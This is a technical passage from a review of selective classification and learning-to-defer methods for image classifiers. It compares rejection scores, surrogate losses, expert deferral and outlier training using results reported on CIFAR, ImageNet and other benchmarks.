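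SYNC's head also outperformed softmax response on its own network at most coverages, contrary to the pattern Feng and colleagues found. This was partly because softmax response worked less well on the SYNC network. At 50% coverage its error was 5.60%, compared with 4.51% on SelectiveNet, even though the SYNC network was more accurate overall. SYNC's penalty also acts on the class probabilities, so it may have made them worse at ranking while improving the head.

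Mishra and colleagues also give counts that separate labelling from rejection. In percent of all ImageNet100 test images at 70% coverage, they are:

| | SelectiveNet | SYNC |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, label right | 64.54 | 65.01 |
| Answered, label wrong | 5.44 | 4.99 |
| Rejected, label right | 15.60 | 15.16 |
| Rejected, label wrong | 14.42 | 14.84 |

Adding the two rows with the right label gives a known-class accuracy of 80.14% for SelectiveNet and 80.17% for SYNC. Although the classifiers were about equally accurate, SYNC accepted 8% fewer mistakes and its net accuracy was about half a point higher, which is only about 23 images out of 5,000. The gain came from rejecting different images.

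Training this SelectiveNet to decline many inputs did not make its labels less accurate, assuming it was trained for the 70% coverage at which it was tested, as SelectiveNets usually are. For comparison, an ordinary network in the same study had an accuracy of 78.20%.

The comparison omits Self-Adaptive Training and reports the ordinary network only at full coverage, so it can't show whether SYNC's head is better than softmax response on an ordinary network. The networks were also weaker than those of Feng and colleagues, whose ordinary network had an error of 14.32% on ImageNet100, compared with 21.80% here.

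The Deep Gamblers baseline almost certainly failed to train properly. Its error with the abstain output fell from 20.78% at full coverage to only 18.85% at 50%, so it was rejecting images nearly at random. In the earlier study, the same method's error fell from 13.49% to 1.55%.

On CIFAR-100 at 80% coverage, the SYNC head had an error of 13.06%, against 12.25% for SelectiveNet with softmax response. At 60% coverage the SYNC head did better, with 5.65% against 6.43%. These results also depend on the power to which SYNC raises softmax response to set the head's training target. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a power of 1 gave an error of 11.98% at 80% coverage and 8.90% at 60%, while a power of 0.5 gave 13.06% and 6.22%. On Stanford Cars, the head and softmax response had almost equal errors at 80% coverage.

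### The distance to an ideal system

How much room is there for a better score? Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If the classifier's known-class accuracy is a and the coverage is c, the ideal accuracy on answered inputs is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

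The ordinary ImageNet100 network has an accuracy of 85.68%, so at 90% coverage an ideal score would leave an error of 1 − 0.8568/0.9, or 4.8%. The measured error with softmax response was 8.96%, 4.2 points higher. For Self-Adaptive Training the ideal error is 4.0%, because its classifier is more accurate. Its measured error was 4.8 points above that ideal with the abstain output and 4.1 points above it with softmax response. After allowing for classifier accuracy, the abstain output is still the worse score at this coverage.

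No real score could reach this ideal on most tasks. Suppose a classifier is certain to be right on half of its inputs and has an even chance on the other half. Its accuracy is 75%, so the formula gives perfect accuracy at 75% coverage. But even a score equal to each answer's true probability of being right couldn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones in the second half. At 75% coverage, the system has to accept half of the uncertain answers, so its accuracy is 62.5/75, or 83.3%.

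The gap therefore has two parts:

gap = (ideal accuracy − accuracy with the best possible ranking) + (accuracy with the best possible ranking − actual accuracy)

Some error on accepted inputs would remain even with the best possible ranking, which orders inputs by the true probability that the classifier's answer is right. This error depends on the classifier and on how predictable the labels are. Any additional error comes from a worse ranking, and only this ranking error depends on the rejection score. A new head on a frozen classifier can reduce only the ranking error, while joint training can change both.

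Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap further, into unpredictable labels, limits of the classifier, ranking error, chance variation in a finite test set, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training. Their bound can be smaller than the actual gap because its term for the classifier's limits is flawed. For example, that term is zero for a two-class classifier that always predicts class 1 when that class has a probability of 30%. The two-part split above doesn't have this problem.

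Experiments on CIFAR-100 compared softmax response, Self-Adaptive Training and ensembles of five networks. Self-Adaptive Training reduced the total gap slightly, and ensembles reduced it the most. A small network was also trained to predict each classifier's mistakes from its features. If this network can predict mistakes better than softmax response does, the features hold information that a rejection head could use.

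On CIFAR-10, this network's advantage over softmax response grew little during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially for ordinary classifiers but not for Self-Adaptive Training or ensembles, and on Stanford Cars it grew for Self-Adaptive Training as well. A separate head may therefore help more on difficult tasks. However, the plots show only how the advantage changed after the first epoch, so even where the line is flat, the network could have had an advantage from the start.

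### Repairing softmax response after training

A designer can also improve the ranking without a rejection head or any retraining by using temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T before softmax. This never changes a label, but with three or more classes it can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. Recalibrating the confidence scores without changing their order doesn't help, because the system still rejects inputs in the same order.

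Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of −2, −3 and −3 for one input and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. At temperature T = 1, the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the system would reject the second input first. At T = 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so it would reject the first input first. They argue that such swaps are rare because each pair changes order only at isolated temperatures, but a change in temperature reorders every pair whose crossing point lies between the old and new temperatures, which can be many pairs.

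Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found large improvements from this kind of reordering. They tested 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images to tune each score and 45,000 to test it. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, rescaled so that 0 means a perfect ranking of the classifier's mistakes and 1 means a random ranking.

With softmax response, EfficientNet-V2-XL scored 0.44 (lower is better), while VGG16, an older and much less accurate classifier, scored 0.18. No matter how many images EfficientNet-V2-XL rejected, it misclassified at least 5% of the rest. Temperature scaling tuned in the usual way, for accurate probabilities, improved its score to 0.35. Choosing the temperature to minimize the area under the risk-coverage curve improved it to 0.20. This may be why Rabanser and Papernot, who used ordinary temperature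 scaling, found almost no benefit.

The best method for this network doesn't use softmax at all. It subtracts the average logit z̄ from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result:

score = maxₖ (zₖ − z̄) / (Σₖ |zₖ − z̄|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The designer tunes only p. A large p gives small logits little weight in the denominator. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL fell to 0.17 and could answer 55% of images with an error of 2%.

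Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably. VGG16 and the other 25 didn't, so the method falls back on softmax response for them. Cattelan and Silva found that the classifiers with poor rankings tended to be underconfident, giving too much probability to unlikely classes. They suspect this underconfidence comes from modern training techniques that soften the labels, such as blending two images and their labels into one example.

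After the repair, the 84 classifiers ranked almost the same by area under the risk-coverage curve as by accuracy. This result, from far more networks than Feng and colleagues tested, supports their emphasis on the classifier, although these networks differ in accuracy by much more than the gains from an abstain output or a selection head.

The repair needed fewer than 500 labelled ImageNet images to get close to its best result, and it kept its advantage over softmax response when image quality fell. A ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 80.8% on clean images to 58.9% on moderately corrupted ones. Restoring 80.8% accuracy on the images it answered reduced coverage to 52.3% with softmax response and to 58.6% with the repaired score.

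Cattelan and Silva applied the repair only to ordinary classifiers, so their results don't show whether it would also improve networks trained with an abstain output or a selection head, or how those networks' own scores would compare with a repaired baseline.

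## Why a trained abstain target can weaken the classifier

The gambler's loss and the moving targets slightly raised known-class accuracy on ImageNet100. Other losses set the abstain output's target directly from the penalty for rejecting an input. If that penalty is fixed, the ideal class probabilities don't change. When the abstain output means "ask an expert" instead, its targets can flatten the class probabilities or outweigh the classification loss, and accuracy can fall by several points.

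### Two forms of the problem

As in Chow's rule, suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. A score-based system, such as a classifier with an abstain output, computes K+1 scores for K classes and rejects when the last score is the largest. A predictor-rejector system picks the label with a predictor and answers only when a separate function r(x), such as a rejection head, is positive.

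Training can't minimize the cost directly, because the cost jumps between 0, c and 1 and gives no useful gradient. It minimizes a smoother function instead, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing its average over all possible functions leads to the decisions with the lowest average cost. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, so a consistent loss can still produce a poor classifier in practice.

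Training with ordinary cross-entropy and then applying a threshold is already consistent. Ni et al. (2019) proved in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* that if a classifier's average cross-entropy is within ε of the minimum, its average cost with a threshold of 1 − c is within √(2ε) of the minimum. For example, an excess cross-entropy of 0.02 guarantees an excess cost of at most 0.2.

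### Why a separate rejector is hard to train

Chow's rule uses only the largest class probability. Suppose c = 0.2, one input has class probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and another has 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Both are exactly at the threshold of 1 − c = 0.8, so the rejector's output r should be zero for both. But a loss that trains the predictor and rejector together balances rejection against the classification loss, which usually depends on all the probabilities.

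One of the losses that Ni and colleagues analyse is

exp(αr) × Σₖ≠y exp(−α(z_y − zₖ)) + c × exp(−βr),

where α and β are positive constants. With the best possible logits, the sum has an expected value of (Σₖ √ηₖ)² − 1, which is 0.8 for the first input and 1.33 for the second. The loss has its minimum at r = 0 only if β/α equals that value divided by c, which is 4 for the first input and 6.7 for the second. No single setting suits both. With two classes the problem disappears, because the larger probability determines the smaller one. With ten classes, the required ratio ranges from 4 to 20. A low setting rejects too many inputs and a high one accepts too many.

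In a test with eight artificial classes, a similar loss with a high setting rejected nothing at c = 0.2, while thresholded softmax rejected 28% of inputs. On five standard datasets, thresholded softmax did as well as the separate rejectors or better. On one small ten-class dataset, the separate rejectors rejected every test input even at c = 0.4.

Ni and colleagues left open whether any consistent loss of this kind exists for more than two classes. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives three such losses. The simplest replaces the sum with the mean absolute error, 1 − q_y. Its lowest expected value is 1 − maxₖ ηₖ, which depends only on the largest class probability, as Chow's rule requires.

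The drawback is a weak training signal. The upward push on the correct class's logit is q_y(1 − q_y), which is 0.09 when q_y is 0.1, compared with 0.9 for cross-entropy. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that all three losses may be hard to optimize, and in their experiments they only matched existing abstain-output losses. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, tested a related loss in a system that could defer to experts. The system's CIFAR-10 classifier was about 10.5% accurate, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

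Mao and colleagues also give an example in favour of separate functions. On one side of a straight line, the labels are coin flips. On the other side, a second line separates two classes. A linear predictor and a linear rejector solve this problem exactly, but three linear scores of equal steepness can reject only a wedge-shaped region. This limitation depends largely on the equal steepness. If the two class scores are much flatter than the reject score, the wedge widens to almost a half-plane, so an unrestricted linear abstain output can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss.

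### An abstain output that ranks nothing

The score-based form has a simpler solution. The cost of any decision equals

[1 if the decision isn't y] + (1 − c) × [1 if the decision isn't "reject"] − (1 − c).

This gives 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for a rejection. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, replace each bracket with a cross-entropy term and drop the constant:

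−log p_y − (1 − c) log p_r

This has the same form as an earlier loss from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Every training example now has two targets, its own class with a weight of 1 and the abstain output with a weight of 1 − c. The average loss is smallest when each output's probability is its average weight divided by the total weight, 2 − c:

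pₖ = ηₖ / (2 − c) and p_r = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

The abstain output is the largest when 1 − c is at least maxₖ ηₖ, which is Chow's rule. But p_r is the same for every input. With c = 0.2, the ideal outputs are:

| True probabilities | Class outputs | Abstain output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.500 and 0.056 | 0.444 | Answer |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.389 and 0.167 | 0.444 | Reject |

The abstain output works as a fixed threshold inside the softmax, and only the class outputs distinguish the two inputs, so ranking inputs by p_r alone would be useless at this optimum. In a real network, p_r varies only because training hasn't reached the optimum. A designer who wants a different coverage should rank inputs by the ratio of p_r to the largest class output, which in the ideal case gives the same order as softmax response.

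This loss does not distort the ideal classifier. Splitting the softmax as before turns the loss into

−log q_y − log(1 − p_r) − (1 − c) log p_r.

The first term is ordinary K-way cross-entropy, and the other two are minimized by the same p_r on every input. At the optimum, qₖ equals ηₖ. But the network must also keep z_r − L equal to log(1 − c) on every input, and a finite network may lose some accuracy by doing so.

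Mao and colleagues also proved a guarantee for this loss. If the average loss is within ε of its minimum, the cost is within √(2(2 − c)ε) of its minimum. For ε = 0.02 and c = 0.2, the bound is 0.27, slightly weaker than the 0.2 for thresholded softmax.

### Asking an expert

The standard learning-to-defer loss, which Mozannar and Sontag introduced, gives the extra output a weight of 1 when the expert is right and 0 otherwise. The extra output's ideal value, a/(1 + a), varies with the expert's accuracy a, so here it does carry information.

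A weaker classifier can be useful when an expert answers the inputs it abstains on. Mozannar and Sontag describe a linear classifier with two groups of inputs. The expert is perfect on the larger group, which no straight line can separate well. A line fitted to all the inputs does badly on both groups. The best system sends the larger group to the expert and fits the line to the smaller one. The classifier's known-class accuracy on the larger group may then be poor, but the expert answers those inputs.

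Mozannar and Sontag encourage this division of labour with a setting α that multiplies the label's loss on examples the expert gets right. Values below 1 make the classifier concentrate on the expert's mistakes, but they can also change which label it picks. Suppose class 1 has a probability of 0.6 and class 2 has 0.4. The expert is right 95% of the time when class 1 is correct and 10% of the time when class 2 is. With α = 0.5, the average weights on the two classes are 0.315 and 0.38, so even an ideal classifier picks class 2. The expert's weight is 0.61, so the whole system defers this input and the mistake shows up only in known-class accuracy.

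### When asking costs something

Consulting an expert may take time or money. Let d be a fee, between 0 and 1, that the system pays whether the expert is right or wrong. The general loss of Mozannar and Sontag gives each output a weight equal to the highest cost of any decision minus the cost of that output's decision. With the fee included, the weights are:

| Output | Expert right | Expert wrong |
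|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 1 | 1 + d |
| Each wrong class | 0 | d |
| Defer | 1 − d | 0 |

When the expert is wrong, deferring costs more than any wrong label, so every wrong label gets some credit. The average weight on class k is

ηₖ + d(1 − a).

This is equivalent to label smoothing, which trains a classifier with a little probability on every wrong class. With 100 classes, a fee of 0.1 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, each class gets an extra 0.02. These extras add up to 2 and the true probabilities add up to 1, so each class's sum is divided by 3. A class with a true probability of 0.6 ends up with a K-way probability of 0.62/3, or 0.21, and one with 0.3 ends up with 0.11.

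The loss is still consistent, since the classes keep their order and the ideal system defers when a − d is at least maxₖ ηₖ, as it should. But the K-way probabilities are now much flatter, and dividing by 1 − p_r does not restore them. A finite network therefore has to find the right label from a smaller difference between the class probabilities.

*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Narasimhan and colleagues identified this smoothing in 2022 and found that it hampers the classifier's learning. Later work showed that the smoothing grows with the number of classes. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed fitting the deferral rule after training. A 2024 method keeps joint training but uses the network's intermediate predictions to remove the smoothing term.

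In principle, the fee doesn't need to be part of training at all. A network trained without it can defer when

p_r − d(1 − p_r) ≥ maxₖ pₖ,

which gives the same ideal decisions. This depends on p_r being an accurate guide to the expert's accuracy.

### More experts, worse results

With several experts, a system also has to choose whom to ask. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives each expert an extra output with its own cost. In the softmax version without fees, the loss adds −log pⱼ for every expert j who is right. If A is the sum of the experts' accuracies on an input, the ideal class outputs are ηₖ/(1 + A). For class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and experts who are each 80% accurate, they are:

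| Experts | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Gap between classes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.17 |
| Three | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.09 |

Liu and colleagues argue that the smaller gap makes the right label harder to identify. They tested this on ImageNet with simulated experts on dog breeds. Each expert did best on five breeds, was right 75% of the time on other dogs and guessed on everything else. Adding experts should never raise the error, since the system can ignore them. The table gives the whole system's error in percent, with and without PiCCE, a fix that Liu and colleagues propose. "One-vs-all" replaces the joint softmax with an independent sigmoid for each class and each expert.

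| Experts | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 | 45.77 | 42.41 |
| 12 | 46.36 | 41.50 | 57.66 | 42.45 |
| 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 | 66.56 | 42.25 |

The trained abstain target did harm the classifier, and the classifier's own accuracy fell too, but the shrinking gap is a doubtful explanation. In the worked example, class 1 is twice as likely as class 2 in every row, so the ideal difference between their logits never changes. Dividing each class probability by their total restores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whereas the smoothing that a fee causes can't be undone this way.

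The ImageNet experts were also almost always wrong about photographs of anything except dogs, so A was close to zero on those photographs and their class targets barely shrank. Dogs make up 120 of the 1,000 classes, so the error rate on dogs would have had to rise by about 44 points to account for all of the extra 5.3 points of error with softmax. That is unlikely, because the system deferred about 11% of all images, close to the share of dogs, and the experts were right about most dogs.

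The balance of the training loss explains more. Montreuil and colleagues point out that each correct expert adds another loss term, so an example with six correct experts counts about seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. On a typical dog photograph, about 15 of the 20 ImageNet experts were right. Dog photographs, which the network could defer to an expert, therefore had roughly two thirds of the total weight in the loss, up from about a third with four experts.

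The one-vs-all results also count against the gap explanation. With independent sigmoids, the experts' targets don't directly affect the class logits and the class targets don't shrink, yet the error rose most. The increase must have come through the shared layers, which were trained for 20 expert outputs as well as the classes.

For each training example, PiCCE ("Pick the Confident and Correct Expert") rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who are right. The extra weight is then the probability that at least one expert is right, which can't exceed 1. With three independent experts who are each 80% accurate, the gap in the worked example is 0.15 instead of 0.09. PiCCE removed the rise in error on ImageNet but only reduced it on a set of colon tissue images, where the error rose from 1.22% with two experts to 2.04% with eight, compared with 1.32% to 3.35% under the joint softmax.

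Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE lowers the scores of all correct experts except the one it picks. An expert with a small early lead therefore keeps getting picked, and a specialist who is right about rare cases may never be picked. In their artificial test with such a specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on inputs where the specialist and a competing expert were both right, while their own method chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

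### Is softmax to blame?

The joint softmax can also estimate the probability that an expert is correct at more than 100%. Verma and Nalisnick showed this in 2022 and recommended one-vs-all outputs, whose estimates always lie between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues disagreed about the cause, blaming the treatment of the expert as another class rather than softmax itself. They proposed the asymmetric softmax, which pairs a K-way softmax with a binary loss for the expert.

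The one-vs-all and asymmetric softmax repairs both give valid estimates, but one-vs-all class probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so several classes can exceed 0.5 at once. In the asymmetric softmax, the expert's estimate still depends on the class logits, so errors in that estimate change those logits. This effect is small with one expert but adds up with many experts who tend to be right or wrong together.

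Montreuil and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 simulated experts whose answers largely duplicated one another. The table gives known-class accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 91.1 |
| Separate class softmax and expert heads | 90.9 |
| Joint softmax | 89.5 |
| Joint softmax with PiCCE | 89.5 |
| One-vs-all | 85.9 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 77.2 |

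With 32 experts, the asymmetric softmax fell to 68.0%. Near-duplicate experts are its worst case, so this drop doesn't undermine the good results Cao and colleagues got with one expert.

The best joint method in the table, from Montreuil and colleagues, has an ordinary K-way softmax and an independent sigmoid for each expert. It defers when the best expert's estimated accuracy exceeds the top class probability. The system reached 91.9% accuracy, slightly more than the classifier alone. So a softmax over the classes does no harm, and Cao and colleagues were right to defend it. The problem arises when the experts' targets can change the class logits.

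This method also divides a fixed weight among the experts, so adding experts doesn't increase their total influence on the shared layers. This limit may matter as much as the separate outputs. The one-vs-all loss in the ImageNet test also had separate outputs, but the expert part of that loss grew with each added expert.

### Training in two stages

Freezing a trained classifier before training the rejection part, as ConfidNet does, protects the labels completely. Both 2023 papers by Mao, Mohri and Zhong include such a method. In its logistic version, the second stage minimizes

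[1 if the label is wrong] × log(1 + exp(r)) + c × log(1 + exp(−r)).

If the classifier's probability of being wrong on an input is e, the best score is

r = log(c/e).

The system answers when e is below c, which is the right rule for a fixed classifier. With c = 0.2, the score is 0.69 for an input with a 10% chance of error and −0.41 for one with a 30% chance. Unlike the constant abstain output, this score ranks inputs by risk. Changing c only adds a constant to every score, so in the ideal case one trained head works for every cost. Other rejectors may need retraining from scratch for each cost. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) avoids this by putting an adjustable threshold on the score.

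Mao and colleagues report that two-stage training consistently outperformed training an abstain output together with the classes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Their experiments compare trained losses only with each other, so they don't show an advantage over softmax response. As with ConfidNet, the rejection score learned in the second stage can improve on softmax response only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

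The freeze has to include the weights that compute the class logits. In another CIFAR-10 test, with ten human annotators as experts, Montreuil and colleagues froze the network body but still trained the class outputs alongside the expert outputs. With the asymmetric softmax, the classifier's accuracy averaged 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 31 points between runs, so some runs must have failed badly. With separate heads, accuracy stayed at 89.2%.

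Two-stage training also has drawbacks. A frozen classifier can't specialise in the inputs that the expert handles badly, as in Mozannar and Sontag's example with two groups. The second stage can improve on a confidence threshold only if it can predict where the expert does well. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies deferral from one model to another, notes that a learned rule may amount to confidence thresholding when the second model's outputs are hard to predict from the first model's.

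## Training rejection on outlier examples

A network can also learn to reject by training on examples from outside the K trained classes. Most outliers that come up in use will be of kinds not among these examples, so the collection has to be large and varied. For small photographs, the usual collection was 80 Million Tiny Images, until its creators withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced it with OpenImages, a set of nearly nine million photographs that they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels.

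### Three ways to use outliers

With a background class, the outliers have the label K+1, and training uses ordinary cross-entropy over a single softmax covering all K+1 classes. An in/out discriminator is a sigmoid output that uses the same features as the K-way softmax and is trained to separate known inputs from outliers.

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, adds no output at all. For an outlier, the target is an equal probability for each of the K classes, and the loss is

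−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ.

Training teaches the network to assign equal probability to every class on outliers, and the highest class probability (the softmax response) then serves as the rejection score. If an outlier's class logits are 2, 1 and 0, their gradients are 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24, so training lowers the first logit and raises the other two. Training with a background class instead would lower all three.

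A related method, energy fine-tuning, trains a finished classifier further with a penalty on its free energy E = −L, where L is the log-sum-exp of the class logits. A known input adds (E − m_in)² to the loss if E is above a margin m_in, and an outlier adds (m_out − E)² if E is below a higher margin m_out.

### What the outputs estimate

Let P(in) be the probability that a training example with input x is a known one rather than an outlier. Of all training examples with that input, a share P(in) × ηₖ has the label k, and a share 1 − P(in) are outliers. Cross-entropy is smallest when the outputs equal the average target, which leads to the optima that Bitterwolf and colleagues derive:

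| Method | Output for class k | Rejection signal |
|---|---|---|
| Background class | P(in) × ηₖ | p_r = 1 − P(in) |
| In/out discriminator | ηₖ | sigmoid = P(in) |
| Outlier Exposure | P(in) × ηₖ + (1 − P(in))/K | none |
| Energy fine-tuning | ηₖ | E = P(in) × m_in + (1 − P(in)) × m_out |

The energy is a weighted average of the two margins, so it ranks inputs in the same order as P(in). Outlier Exposure adds the same amount to every class's probability, and the background class multiplies every class's probability by the same number. In theory, then, none of the four methods changes the predicted label.

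P(in) depends on how common an input is among the known examples compared with how common it is among the training outliers. Training barely constrains the estimate for an input unlike anything in either set.

### Three scores

P(in) and the class probabilities can be combined into three rejection scores, where a low score means "reject":

s₁ = P(in)

s₂ = P(in) × maxₖ ηₖ

s₃ = P(in) × (maxₖ ηₖ − 1/K) + 1/K

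With a background class, s₁ is one minus the abstain output, and s₂ is the largest of the K class outputs. Softmax response after Outlier Exposure is s₃. A designer with either a background class or a discriminator can compute all three. The scores can disagree, as these two inputs to a two-class system show:

| Input | P(in) | Top class probability | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
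| B | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Both s₁ and s₂ would reject B first, while s₃ would reject A first, because subtracting 1/K gives the classifier's confidence more weight. With 100 classes, 1/K is so small that s₂ and s₃ are nearly the same.

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the weakness of s₃ with a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best class probabilities for a photograph of that side are all 1/K. If the training outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to give the same output for a chip, so s₃ can't distinguish the two, although s₁ and s₂ can. Confusing them does little harm if the system should decline both pictures anyway, but it matters if rejected coins go to a person who can turn them over.

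A simple argument also supports s₂. Suppose that answering an outlier and giving a wrong label each have a loss of 1, and that rejecting any input has a loss of c. An answer is then right with probability s₂ = P(in) × maxₖ ηₖ, so Chow's rule rejects when s₂ is below 1 − c. This holds only if outliers are as common in use as in training.

### Accuracy on the known classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the same type of network with each method, using the same schedule and image augmentation. Each training step used 128 known images and, for methods that train on outliers, 256 outliers. For energy fine-tuning, they trained the plain classifier for another ten epochs. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the main runs and then as an average over five runs with the standard deviation.

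| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, five runs | CIFAR-100, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 95.16 | 77.16 | – | – |
| Background class | 95.21 | 77.61 | 95.29 ± 0.10 | 77.30 ± 0.35 |
| In/out discriminator | 95.28 | 77.35 | 95.21 ± 0.07 | 77.11 ± 0.19 |
| Outlier Exposure | 95.06 | 77.19 | 95.11 ± 0.04 | 77.13 ± 0.23 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 94.13 | 73.47 | – | – |

The paper says that all the methods that use outliers are more accurate than the plain classifier on CIFAR-10, but its figures for Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning contradict this. The differences among the first four rows are also too small to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the classifier with a background class got only five more images right out of 10,000 in the main run. On CIFAR-100, its gain was 0.45 points in the main run but 0.14 in the five-run average, and the discriminator's small gain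 disappears in that average. The plain classifier was run only once, so even these comparisons are rough.

Bitterwolf and colleagues don't say whether they take the predicted label from the largest of the K class outputs or the largest of all K+1. They list accuracy beside s₂ and s₃, which use the class outputs, so the figures are probably known-class accuracy. If the predicted label could also be the background class, every known image assigned to it would count as an error, and the true known-class accuracy would be at least as high as the reported figure, so in either case the background class didn't harm the classifier.

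Energy fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 3.7 points, but it doesn't always lose that much. The inventors' published models, fine-tuned on Tiny Images, had accuracies of 95.22% and 75.70%, compared with 94.84% and 75.96% for plain classifiers.

The choice of outliers affects accuracy more than the choice between a background class and a discriminator does. The next table lists the main runs with different outlier sets. Restricted ImageNet groups many of ImageNet's animal classes into nine, and its training outliers are the remaining ImageNet classes.

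| Known classes | Training outliers | Plain | Background class | Discriminator | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 94.84 | 95.63 | 96.08 | 95.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 94.84 | 94.51 | 94.71 | 94.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 75.96 | 75.82 | 76.52 | 76.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN house numbers | 75.96 | 75.21 | 75.97 | 75.78 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 96.34 | 97.50 | 97.59 | 97.10 |

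Accuracy rose by about a point when the outliers were photographs from the same source as the known images. The CIFAR images, for example, were drawn from Tiny Images. Using house numbers as outliers did not raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it slightly. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that the extra photographs help the network learn better features, while features learned from house numbers do little to help it recognise animals and vehicles. The results fit that explanation, except for those of the background class on CIFAR-100 with Tiny Images.

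### Near and far outliers

The same study measured the share of outliers that each system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so lower figures are better. The test outliers included house numbers, classrooms, faces and two kinds of noise. The hardest were near outliers, which are much like the known images. These were CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network and CIFAR-10 images for a CIFAR-100 network.

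| Method and score | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, softmax response | 53.01 | 60.43 | 67.57 | 80.55 |
| Background class, s₁ | 18.83 | 72.00 | 31.14 | 93.94 |
| Background class, s₂ | 16.52 | 55.16 | 33.32 | 84.50 |
| Discriminator, s₁ | 19.56 | 77.50 | 31.86 | 95.25 |
| Discriminator, s₂ | 16.00 | 58.80 | 33.01 | 82.71 |
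| Outlier Exposure, s₃ | 15.20 | 54.05 | 35.03 | 84.64 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.59 | 65.60 | 35.91 | 92.76 |

All the methods that train on outliers greatly reduce the average share of outliers accepted, though the easy noise images account for part of the reduction. On near outliers, the reject output alone does worse than a plain classifier that has never seen an outlier. The discriminator accepted 95.25% of CIFAR-100 images, which is no better than accepting 95% of all images at random. Its AUROC there was 48%, compared with 76% for the plain classifier.

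The reject output learned to separate CIFAR images from OpenImages photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same source and look alike, so near outliers resemble the known images more than the training outliers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on Tiny Images instead, the CIFAR-10 network's background output accepted 25% of near outliers, compared with 63% for a plain classifier. But with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, even a network trained on Tiny Images accepted 82%, the same as a plain classifier.

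Multiplying by the class confidence, as s₂ does, fixes the problem on CIFAR-10 and reduces it on CIFAR-100, where the plain classifier still does slightly better. But s₂ is worse at rejecting far outliers. The CIFAR-100 network with a background class accepted 12% of house-number images with s₁ and 37% with s₂. Bitterwolf and colleagues still recommend s₂ as the safest choice when nobody knows which outliers to expect. With s₂, the background class accepted 19.6% of outliers and the discriminator 18.4%, averaged over all their main image collections, so the choice between the two designs matters little here.

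At this threshold, each system also rejects 500 of the 10,000 known test images. The CIFAR-10 network with a background class correctly labels 9,521 of the 10,000 before any are rejected. Its net accuracy is 95.0% if the rejected images include all its mistakes and 90.2% if they include none. That range is far larger than any difference in known-class accuracy between the two designs, so a score that rejects likely mistakes along with outliers helps net accuracy more than a slightly better classifier does.

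A network learns little from outliers that are too easy to recognise. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, a discriminator trained to reject house numbers recognised them perfectly but accepted 73% of other outliers on average, more than a plain classifier did. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that resizing the two image sets by different methods was enough to ruin training. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy by detecting traces of the resizing, which didn't help it reject any other outliers.

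### One network or two

Bitterwolf and colleagues got worse rejection when they trained the classifier and the discriminator as two separate networks, which could avoid any interference. With s₃ as the score, the separate networks accepted 21.4% of outliers on CIFAR-10 and 41.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 16.1% and 33.1% for one shared network.

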